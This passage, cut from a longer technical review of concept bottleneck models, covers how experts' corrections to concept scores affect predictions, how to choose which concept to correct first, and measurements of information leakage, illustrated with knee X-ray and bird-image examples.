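In a third test, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. Each species had its own type of background in training and a different one at test time. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models between 48.2% and 49.6%. They suggest that because several species share each concept, a concept such as "black wing" appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes any one background less useful for predicting it. This protects only against irrelevant features that correlate with the class, not those that correlate with a concept. If a hospital's X-rays of knees with bone spurs all carried the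 same marker, the model could learn to predict spurs from the marker. Even in this test, the concept scores had an error of about 0.07, roughly twice that on ordinary CUB photographs, although the pasting may have caused some of the increase.

### Why the most accurate model may respond badly to corrections

On the knees, correcting two findings to match the dataset's labels reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but say that careful human studies would be needed to establish this. One reason for caution is that the same readers rated both joint space narrowing and the grade, so a corrected narrowing value may partly reflect their judgment of the grade.

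Independent training gave the worst knee predictions of the three schemes before any correction and the best after all ten concepts were corrected. It also responded better to corrections than the other schemes on the birds, although joint training was more accurate without them. Independent training responded better because its class layer learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply.

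Suppose a knee's grade is 3 if it has a spur and 0 if it does not, and the concept predictor is too timid. It outputs 0.6 for knees with a spur and 0.3 for knees without. Sequential training can fit the class layer

grade = 10 × (score − 0.3)

which gets every grade right. Now a radiologist confirms a spur by replacing 0.6 with 1, and the grade becomes 7 on a scale that ends at 3. Independent training fits grade = 3 × score. Left alone, that model predicts 1.8 and 0.9, which is poor, but after a correction it predicts exactly 3 or 0.

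On the birds, part of the difference may come from the stand-in logits that the sequential and joint models needed for "yes" and "no". When Koh and colleagues fed probabilities to the class layer of a joint model instead, its error rose from 0.199 to 0.224, but corrections worked better. Concept accuracy alone also does not determine how well corrections work. Replacing the small network that predicts the knee grade with a linear layer did not change the concept predictions of the independent and sequential models, but it made corrections less effective.

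### Which concept to correct first

A radiologist can check ten findings, but checking 112 attributes for every bird is impractical. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares correcting concepts in a random order with choosing the order by rules based on the model's output. The simplest rule starts with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. On the bird data, this rule halved the species error after 12 corrections, while a random order needed 43.

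Uncertainty alone ignores how much a concept matters. Take again the invented knee with scores of 0.8 for narrowing, 0.2 for a spur and 0.6 for sclerosis, class weights of 2, 3 and 1, and a total of −0.4, which means "not severe". The most uncertain finding is sclerosis. But no answer about sclerosis can change the decision, because a yes raises the total only to 0 and a no lowers it to −1. Another of the rules that Shin and colleagues tested ranks each concept by

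p × D(yes) + (1 − p) × D(no)

where p is its predicted probability and D measures how far each answer would move the class probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This comes to about 0.13 for the spur, 0.05 for narrowing and 0.03 for sclerosis. The rule asks about the spur first, even though the model is fairly sure there is none, because a yes would overturn the diagnosis.

The best rule for choosing which concepts to correct varies with the data. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compared uncertainty with expected information gain, which picks the concept most likely to reduce doubt about the class. For one model, five corrections chosen by uncertainty gave 87.9% accuracy on the birds, against 84.4% for information gain. On the everyday objects of CIFAR-10, uncertainty gave 71.4% and information gain 78.7%. Reusing past corrections also saves effort. *Learning to Intervene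 on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of known mistakes, which flags new images that resemble them and can apply the earlier corrections automatically.

No rule for choosing which concepts to correct can make up for missing concepts. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error fell to zero on the birds but stayed around 29% on SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions labelled by dermatologists. In synthetic data with half of the relevant concepts hidden, it stayed around 13%. The corrections for the birds came from the pooled species lists, and answering all 112 questions from such a list nearly amounts to naming the species, which makes the zero error less impressive.

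### Letting one correction change the other scores

If a person tells a standard bottleneck model that a bird is mainly yellow, its score for "yellow crown" stays where it was. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the correction spread. Their model predicts a Gaussian distribution over all the concept logits, with a mean μᵢ for each concept and a covariance Σᵢⱼ for each pair. When a person corrects concept i and its logit moves to a new value η, the mean of every other logit j moves by

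(Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ) × (η − μᵢ)

so concepts that usually occur together rise and fall together.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the Gaussian with a set of typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes, which the model learns without labels for them. For each image, the model predicts the probability of each latent class and of each concept within that class. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to two types of joint for the invented knee.

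| Finding | If the joint is worn | If it is not | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Spur | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sclerosis | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The radiologist reports a spur. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the joint is worn rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.875

Only the weights on the table's two columns change. The probability of sclerosis becomes 0.875 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.30 ≈ 0.83, and that of narrowing rises to about 0.88. In a standard model, this correction raises the total from −0.4 to 2.0. Here the average total reaches about 2.4 because the other two findings also become more likely.

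This calculation avoids a weakness of the Gaussian version. To choose the new value η, Vandenhirtz and colleagues move the corrected logit towards the answer as far as a 99% confidence region allows. For a single correction, that distance is always 2.58 standard deviations, even if the model was already nearly certain of the right answer. Confirming a score can therefore shift all the related ones. With latent classes, an answer that every class already predicted changes almost nothing. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the Gaussian model's accuracy drops after the first few corrections, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes to its large shifts.

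On the birds, five corrections raised accuracy to 96.9% with latent classes, 87.5% with the Gaussian model and 76.8% with a hard bottleneck that treats concepts separately. The bird data favour latent classes because the pooled labels contain only 200 combinations, so a few corrections can almost identify the right one. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where CLIP labelled each image and the labels vary within a class. Accuracy there, averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, was 84.5%, 83.0% and 81.9%, in the same order.

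Spreading corrections by correlation is sound as long as each correction describes what is in the image. A spur in the knee is evidence of sclerosis, whichever causes the other. But the correlations hold for typical knees. If an old injury produced the spur and the bone around it is healthy, the model will raise a sclerosis score that should fall, and the radiologist will have to correct that score too.

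### When the person correcting is wrong

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also simulated careless users by reversing each answer with a fixed probability. These are the average accuracies on the birds over the whole sequence of corrections:

| Model | No mistakes | 10% of answers wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck, concepts separate | 96.0% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| Gaussian dependence | 98.0% | 94.2% | 82.7% |
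| Latent classes | 99.3% | 95.9% | 82.3% |
| Latent classes, allowing for mistakes | | 97.4% | 93.7% |

At a 20% error rate, the order of the first three rows reverses, though the differences are small, because a model that spreads right answers also spreads wrong ones. The simulated user is also much less accurate than the models, which get about 95% of the bird concepts right unaided, so many of these "corrections" replace a right answer with a wrong one.

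The method in the last row treats each answer as evidence that may be mistaken. In the knee example with a 20% error rate, the chance that the answer is "spur" is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.41 if the joint is worn, and 0.23 if it is not. After that answer, the probability of a worn joint rises to only 0.64, and the sclerosis score to 0.68 instead of 0.83. Later answers that fit a worn joint would raise both further. This calculation assumes that the error rate is known and that mistakes are independent. However, somebody who confuses "rufous" with "red" will do so on every bird.

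In the robot task of *Measuring What Matters*, the first expert-level correction gave nearly all the benefit. A plain bottleneck model reached 89.8% accuracy when the expert could correct one concept per robot, and 90.6% with no limit. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that a few wrong corrections do little harm to models trained on clean labels but much more to models trained on noisy ones. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains the model to decide when to hand a concept to an expert who can make mistakes. Participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) intervened more often when the model had a concept wrong.

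Correcting concepts by hand can itself introduce errors. If a branch hides a bird's wing, a common practice is to set all the wing colours to zero. In the class layer's input, a zero means that the wing is not that colour, so a hidden black wing is entered as not black. When Shin and colleagues applied this practice to photographs on which the model already had every concept right, the species error rose more than sevenfold. Koh and colleagues had avoided this problem by correcting only the concepts for visible parts.

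Pooled labels cause a less obvious version of the problem. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, so pooling gives that label to all of them, including a minority with white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tends to identify this minority correctly only if it scores their underparts as black. A user who truthfully enters "white" can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

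### True corrections that make the prediction worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure with correctors who never make mistakes. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the model's average loss after the corrections minus its average loss with no corrections. Their models have extra unlabelled units alongside the concept scores to compensate for an incomplete list of concepts.

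The proof uses a model with one labelled concept, such as a spur, and one finding that nobody labelled. C is 1 if the spur is present and 0 if not, U is defined the same way for the other finding, and the correct output is C + 3U. The unlabelled unit stores whether U differs from the model's own spur score (1 if it does, 0 if not), rather than U itself. The class layer can recover U by comparing the unit with the score.

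Suppose a knee has both findings, so the correct output is 4, but the model misses the spur. Its spur score is 0 and U is 1, so the unlabelled unit is 1, meaning "differs". From these two values the class layer computes that U is 1 and outputs 0 + 3 = 3. The radiologist then corrects the score to 1. The unit stays at 1, so the class layer now computes that U is 0 and outputs 1. The correction has increased the error from 1 to 3, and a larger weight on U could make the increase arbitrarily large. Verghese and colleagues show that this can happen even when a model almost exactly meets two conditions that earlier work had proposed as a safeguard against harmful leakage.

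Partial corrections can also do harm in a plain bottleneck without extra units. Suppose the class layer adds two scores with equal weight, and their errors e₁ and e₂ average zero. The mean squared error of the total is var(e₁) + var(e₂) + 2cov(e₁, e₂). Correcting the first score leaves var(e₂). That is an increase whenever

cov(e₁, e₂) < −var(e₁)/2

so correcting one of two scores whose errors tend to cancel exposes the other error. Correcting both removes the problem, but few users will correct everything.

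How often corrections do harm depends on the training. In synthetic data with five labelled concepts, Verghese and colleagues tried correcting the concepts in all 120 possible orders. Without any training for corrections, 84% of the orders passed through at least one state that was worse than no correction. One known remedy is to include in the training objective the loss measured after all concepts have been corrected. This removed the harm once all five concepts had been corrected, but not at the steps before that.

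On CUB they trained models on 80 lists of 50 attributes, using the labels of individual photographs, and sampled 512 orders of correcting the concepts for each. Even with that remedy, 91.2% of the orders included a harmful state. They then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss, and the share fell to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. Lists that left more of the species unexplained led to more harm.

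The 91.2% includes any average increase in loss above 0.00000001, even negligible ones. At the worst point along the sampled orders, the loss was on average 0.0054 above its starting value, which corresponds to multiplying the probability of the right species by about 0.995. The second penalty cut this increase to 0.0004. These are averages over all the test photographs, so they can hide serious damage to a few. On this evidence, partial corrections to such models are usually a little harmful at some point and rarely disastrous.

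Correcting concepts by hand lowers accuracy more when the concept scores never had a fixed meaning. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tested a label-free bottleneck, which learns its concept scores from CLIP. On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 corrections.

### What successful corrections show about alignment

When someone replaces every concept score with its true value, the part of the model that reads the image no longer affects the prediction. A concept predictor that output random numbers would give the same result. The 99.8% accuracy that *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* reports on bird images with every concept corrected therefore measures only the class layer. It shows that the layer responds sensibly to true concept values. If it didn't, every explanation would be misleading.

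Researchers can also improve corrections without changing the concept predictions. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) made ordinary networks correctable using only a small set of images with concept labels. They trained a probe to predict the concepts from a layer's activations. To apply a correction, they searched for new activations close to the original ones from which the probe predicts the corrected values, then passed those to the rest of the network. They measured success by intervenability, which is the average loss before corrections minus the average loss after them.

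They then fine-tuned the network to increase this measure. The main version of their procedure adjusts only the layers after z, so the activations and the probe's readings do not change. Corrections nevertheless became considerably more effective, and on chest x-rays they worked better on the fine-tuned networks than on concept bottleneck models. In the CUB experiments of Verghese and colleagues, training for the fully corrected case removed the harm at the end of the sequence of corrections, even though the concept scores became less accurate, with their mean squared error rising from 0.141 to 0.156.

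Failed corrections are also hard to interpret. Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with very little weight on the concept loss, and replacing its scores with the true concept values slightly increased its error. They attribute this to scores that matched the concepts less well. But the predictor that turned a confirmed spur into a grade of 7 failed in the same way, even though its score could depend only on the spur. Its scale was wrong, and using a different value for "yes" would have fixed it.

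Correcting only some of the scores is a little more informative, because the prediction still depends on the rest. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the scores of concepts labelled as present, which increased accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 87.1%, and used a control that shuffles which label goes with which unit. This control can detect a class layer that benefits from any large edit, regardless of the concept. But the experiment still tests how the model uses a score after someone has changed it. If the spur score actually responds to a marker that one hospital prints on its films of severe cases, a radiologist can correct the score's occasional errors, the class layer will respond properly, and the experiment will succeed. Detecting the fault requires testing the model on a film with the marker covered and the spur still visible.

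## Measurements of what concept scores carry beyond their labels

A sclerosis score can match the radiologist's label on every knee and still contain other information, because a yes-or-no label determines only whether the score should be high or low. Leakage is the part of that extra information that helps predict the class. Researchers detect it by comparing how well the scores predict the class with how well the labels do.

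### Predicting what the labels cannot

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a case in which the labels contain no information. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels are "no" for every image, so using them to tell odd digits from even ones is no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. A second network, given the first network's predicted probabilities for the two concepts, classified 69% of the digits correctly as odd or even.

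Training was sequential, so the odd-or-even task had no influence on the concept scores, but they still varied from image to image. The variation in the "is a 4" score cannot have measured resemblance to a 4, because the network had never seen one. This score had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' first principal component, the weighted sum of pixels that varies most, and this component alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a probability depends on how far an image lies from the concept's decision boundary as well as which side it falls on.

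Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts, made by cutting the space of images with random planes. With 100 of these, a network predicted whether a number was odd or even with 78.3% accuracy from the yes-or-no labels and 92.4% from the soft scores. Strictly, only the 14-point difference is leakage, because the information behind the 78.3% is in the labels themselves. The researchers, however, take the 78.3% as a warning that hard scores may not prevent leakage.

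In another experiment, the model had labels for only two of the three concepts that determined the answer. The concepts were independent and yes-or-no, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. When the two labelled concepts agree, they determine the answer, and when they disagree, the third decides it. The two labels alone therefore allow at most 75% accuracy and an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with just two scores reached an AUC of 0.999. Each score predicted its own concept with an AUC of about 0.97 and the unlabelled concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

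Adding a third, unlabelled unit reduced the leakage but did not remove it. The labelled scores still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.69. The new unit's own AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, and Mahinpei and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to capture the concept consistently. But an AUC near 0 is a near-perfect prediction with the sign reversed, and training does not favour either sign for an unlabelled unit. The wide spread therefore suggests that the unit often did capture the concept, with one sign or the other.

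### How a small difference can encode the class

Suppose every knee in a collection has sclerosis, half of them are grade 2 and half are grade 3. A network outputs 0.79 for the grade 2 knees and 0.83 for the grade 3 knees. Both values round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect. If the class layer computes

500 × (score − 0.81)

it gets −10 for the milder knees and +10 for the worse ones, and separates them almost without error.

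The concept loss barely penalises this. The average cross-entropy is 0.2110 for scores of 0.79 and 0.83, compared with 0.2107 if both scores are 0.81. The task loss falls from 0.693, the value for a 50/50 guess, to almost zero. Using the two different scores would therefore lower the joint training loss unless the concept loss had a weight of more than about 2,000.

Correcting the score then erases the extra information it carried. If a radiologist confirms the sclerosis by entering 1, the class layer computes 500 × 0.19 = 95 and predicts grade 3 for every knee.

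A difference like this can also be legitimate. If sclerosis is easier to see in the worse knees, a higher probability is correct for them. The problem is that the class layer uses the difference, which nobody could guess from the name "sclerosis".

### What it costs to pass only yes or no

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to make hard scores as accurate as soft ones. They trained the class predictor on the true yes-or-no concept labels. For a new image, the model samples 200 sets of yes-or-no answers from the concept predictor's probabilities and averages the resulting class predictions. Moving one concept from 0.79 to 0.83 can shift that average by at most 0.04, and the class predictor cannot learn to amplify the shift.

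One reason hard models lose accuracy is that they usually predict each concept separately. Suppose a wing is either black or brown and the model gives each colour a probability of 0.5. If it draws each colour separately, it will pick both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concept values already drawn. Once the model has drawn "black", it can give "brown" a very low probability.

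They tested this on the birds and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". In this table, a model's concept predictions count as correct only if all of them are right.

| Model | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, species right | Hospital, all concepts right | Hospital, score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
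| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard, concepts separate | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The third row shows the clearest sign of leakage. That model got all 112 bird concepts right in only one photograph in a thousand, yet it named the correct species in 82.1% of all photographs. Getting every concept right is hard, and a model with 99% accuracy on each concept and independent errors would do it only 32% of the time. Even so, the model can hardly have been predicting the species from the concepts as labelled.

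On the birds, the model with hard scores did 3.2 percentage points worse than the best soft model. Predicting the concepts in sequence recovered 2.2 of those points, but training took about five times as long on the birds and seven times as long on the hospital records. The bird comparison favours the hard models somewhat, because their class predictor had two layers and the soft models' had one.

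The two bird figures in the last row, 81.4% and 81.7%, are almost equal, as they would be if the concept predictor first recognised the species and then output that species' pooled labels. Hard scores prevent the class predictor from using extra information in the scores, but they do not prevent this shortcut.

For missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, 100 for the birds and 20 for the hospital records. A small extra network estimates these units from the named concepts, so the user can switch the side channel off and get a prediction that rests on the named concepts alone. The side channel also gives a measure of how complete the concept list is:

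completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I(y; c) is the mutual information between the class and the concepts, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the class. The denominator measures the same reduction when the image is also known. In the "at least two of three" task, the two labelled concepts remove half a bit of uncertainty and the full input removes one bit, so completeness is 0.5.

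When Havasi and colleagues withheld some of the concepts, the hard model with a side channel was as accurate as the joint soft model. Corrections still worked, though less well on the birds when only one or two groups of attributes had labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had found that unlabelled units made corrections much less effective. The results probably differ because the class predictor in Havasi and colleagues' hard model learned from true concept values throughout.

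### Leakage in bits

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the comparison between scores and labels into two measures. The first is concepts-task leakage (CTL). For one concept it is

CTL = max(0, I(score; y)/H(y) − I(label; y)/H(y))

where H(y) is the entropy of the class, its total uncertainty in bits. The average over all concepts gives the model's CTL. A score that carries less information about the class than its label counts as zero, because that indicates poor concept prediction.

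For example, with four equally common classes, H(y) is 2 bits, and the label for a concept present in exactly two of them gives 1 bit of information about the class. If the concept's score gives 1.4 bits, the leakage is 1.4/2 − 1/2 = 0.2. The maximum leakage here is 0.5, which a score would reach if it took a different value for each class, such as 0.05, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.95. Each of these values would still round to the right label.

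The second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), asks whether two scores reveal more about each other than their labels do:

ICL = max(0, I(scoreᵢ; scoreⱼ)/√(H(scoreᵢ)H(scoreⱼ)) − I(labelᵢ; labelⱼ)/√(H(labelᵢ)H(labelⱼ)))

Ordinary accuracy may not reveal either kind of leakage at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on rendered 3D shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true labels, the first model's class accuracy stayed the same, while the second's fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage measures distinguished the two models without replacing any scores. They also stayed close to zero for hard models, as they should, whereas an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did not.

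The researchers then trained many models on eight versions of five datasets and compared leakage with the accuracy lost after full correction. The correlation for CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. ICL's correlations were mostly weaker. On the birds, CTL reached 0.72, against 0.44 for the older measure. On a set of skin lesions, CTL reached 0.49 and the older measure −0.06. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy, so on medical images a high CTL score is a useful sign that accuracy may drop, but it doesn't reliably predict by how much.

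A model can respond poorly to corrections without any leakage, so this response is also an imperfect standard for testing a leakage measure. The invented model that turned a confirmed spur into a grade of 7 had only two scores, 0.3 and 0.6, one for each label. Its scores carried exactly the label's information, so its leakage was zero. Parisini and colleagues nevertheless treat a poor response to corrections as certain evidence of leakage.

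The measures can also report leakage when a score reflects only the intended concept. Suppose experts label any growth of at least two millimetres a "spur", and the score rises smoothly with the growth's size. If larger spurs go with worse arthritis, the score carries more information about the grade than the label does. CTL counts the difference as leakage, even though a radiologist would easily understand the score. CTL therefore measures how far scores depart from the labels, which is the same as how far they depart from the concept only when the labels capture everything the concept includes.

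CTL can also miss information because it examines one score at a time, while a class layer can use the difference between two. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a network that makes "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats and slightly less probable for dogs. If both scores also vary a lot from picture to picture, neither score alone indicates much about the class. CTL and ICL can also be low because a model bypasses its concept scores. In *Measuring What Matters*, an energy-based model had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of zero, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a plain bottleneck, because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

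*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage without estimating information. The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or the class, and retrains the model. Any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the concepts. The second test checks whether accuracy falls when the model receives all the true concept values. The latent-class model passed both tests, while the label-free bottleneck leaked strongly.

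### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues varied their models to find the causes of leakage, and one was giving the concept loss too little weight. Raising the weight reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero, and at very high weights the models often failed to learn the task. Logits leaked more than probabilities and had a higher minimum, because they are unbounded and give the network more room to store information. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

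The remaining cause is less obvious because it comes from using a linear class layer, which people choose for its interpretability. Some tasks are not linear. For example, the answer might be "yes" when exactly one of two findings is present. No weighted sum of the labels can express this rule, but a weighted sum of slightly distorted scores can.

| Findings present | First score | Second score | Sum | Correct answer |
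|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First only | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Second only | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |

Every score rounds to the right label, and a cut-off at 1.3 gets every answer right. But each score now depends on the other finding, which violates condition D1. In the experiments, using a linear layer on a non-linear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, and giving the concept loss more weight generally did not offset the increase.

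Concept embedding models leak by design, because their vectors have extra capacity to carry information beyond the concept labels. On CUB, these models keep nearly the same accuracy when up to 90% of the concepts are removed. Putting more weight on the concept loss increased the information that each vector held about other concepts, although in ordinary bottlenecks it reduces how much the scores hold.

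Parisini and colleagues also describe a form of leakage that makes corrections look more effective than they are. Because an embedding model is trained with corrections, it can learn to put more information about the class into whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the true label. A correction then selects the more informative vector, and accuracy rises even if the concept itself contributes little. They found this on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others.

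### A constraint the concept loss leaves out

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing in the objective penalizes other information in the unit. A unit could therefore encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss.

The paper's remedy adds the missing requirement. If z is the value of a unit and c its concept, the aim is

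I(z; x | c) = 0

so that anyone who already knows the concept learns nothing more about the image from the unit. In practice, the method chooses a target for each answer, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the unit and its target. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the unit.

For the two groups of sclerotic knees, 0.79 and 0.83 are about 1.32 and 1.59 as logits. With that much noise, the best possible class layer could tell the groups apart only 55% of the time. If the network moved them further apart, for example to 2 and 4, this would rise to 84%. But every knee would then be 1 away from the target of 3, so the penalty would be higher than if both groups were at 3, where the unit contains no information about the grade.

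The researchers withheld some known factors from the concept list. They then estimated the share of uncertainty about those factors that the units removed, beyond what the concept labels already explained. MPI3D consists of images of single objects, and the class is the object's shape.

| Model | Leakage, MPI3D | Class accuracy, MPI3D | Leakage, CIFAR-10 | Class accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Leakage, CUB | Class accuracy, CUB |
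|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Bottleneck with low penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Bottleneck with high penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The argument holds up very well on MPI3D. The listed concepts, such as colour and size, give little information about shape, and a model that passes only yes-or-no answers reached 24.2% accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck reached 99.9%, and almost all of the extra accuracy came from leakage. A high enough penalty removed the leakage, and accuracy fell to what the concepts can support. The bottleneck's units also held information about the object's vertical position, which is irrelevant to the task, so leakage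 does not require an incentive from the task loss. Even a low penalty removed this information.

The penalty does much less on photographs. At its highest setting it reduced leakage on CIFAR-10 only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and the paper states that complete removal remains difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy on CUB barely fell, from 96.3% to 95.8%. If a spur is labelled only as present or absent, the penalty also discourages scores that vary with its size, so it is safest where the labels are as detailed as the concept.

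In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue examine the layer that feeds the concept scores. They group a network's filters by how similarly the filters respond, then measure whether the filters in each group favour the same concept (coherence) and whether the filters relevant to a concept sit in one group (coverage). Their integrity score is the geometric mean of the two. On CUB, a concept embedding model had slightly higher concept accuracy than a plain bottleneck (91.5% against 90.8%) but lower integrity (0.36 against 0.50). Adding a training term that pulls each group together raised the plain bottleneck's integrity to 0.62 and left its concept accuracy almost unchanged.

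So two models with similar concept accuracy can compute their scores from quite differently organised features. It is harder to tell whether a higher integrity score means less leakage. With only 10% of the concept labels, the plain bottleneck's class accuracy fell from 65.3% to 10.4%, while the model with the extra term still reached 63.5%. Huang and colleagues see this as efficient use of labels. But the embedding model still reached 59.4%, and it is known to stay accurate without most of its concepts because it leaks. All the figures come from single training runs, and Huang and colleagues state that their experiments do not measure leakage directly.

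### Whether some leakage is necessary

Most of this work treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that a useful model often cannot do without it. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model restricted to the listed concepts has an accuracy ceiling, and people will not use a model that is much less accurate than the alternative. The missing information has to reach the class layer somehow. Leakage is benign, on this account, if the model's internal values divide into a part for each concept, which a correction overwrites, and a residual r, with two conditions:

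- Sufficiency: the residual contains everything in the image that is relevant to the class and missing from the concepts.
- Localisation: the class-relevant information about each concept sits in the part that a correction overwrites.

For the knees, the residual could include a finding nobody labelled, but it should not contain a second copy of the spur score, because the class layer could keep using the copy after a radiologist corrected the original.

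To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training objective the task loss after full correction. The lowest value this loss can reach with a given residual is

H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

The first term depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means putting more of the missing information into r. There is no similar proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation occurs because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a supplied concept value is simpler than rebuilding it elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, an ordinary network trained with the extra loss but no concept loss learned to respond to corrections made on 22 arbitrarily assigned units. Those units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

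The main evidence comes from CUB with 22 of its 112 concepts. A bottleneck with 500 additional unlabelled units, trained with the new loss, was 73.3% accurate, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without those units. Concept AUC was nearly the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%, and corrections improved the leaky model's predictions. To check whether the two models used concepts similarly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. Two independently trained bottlenecks shared 4.5, and a leaky model without the new loss shared 2.0 with the independent one.

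These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence about how the model decides. Five concept weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' total, while 500 unlabelled units with values of 1 and weights of 0.1 add 50. The largest weights can therefore match even when the decision depends mostly on unlabelled units, and the 26-point gain in accuracy shows that those units matter a great deal.

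Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such objections that an explanation from an incomplete concept list is partial with or without leakage, and that claims about lost interpretability cannot be tested until somebody defines interpretability. The first point is fair, but the two explanations are partial in different ways. Without leakage, the explanation covers everything the model used to reach its decision, though the decision is less accurate. Leakage improves the decision by adding information that the explanation leaves out, and the user cannot see how much is missing in a particular case.

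*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting controlled leakage about the task when concepts are missing but considering leakage from one concept into another always undesirable. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that sufficiency and localisation together are not enough to guard against harmful corrections.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the tumour-grade score comes to encode whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Parisini and colleagues would add the missing concept or, failing that, conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga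 would instead let a residual carry the information. The tumour-grade score would then be readable only if it did not encode the spread. A high concept AUC cannot confirm this, because the two models of 3D shapes both had perfect AUCs but very different leakage.

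## Tests of whether a concept score responds to the right evidence

A bone-spur score should change when the spur changes, but not when only the printing on the film changes. Researchers test this by mapping the pixels that influence a score, covering part of the image, or changing only one feature. Most of these tests have used bird images, with poor results, and far fewer have used x-rays.

### Maps of influential pixels

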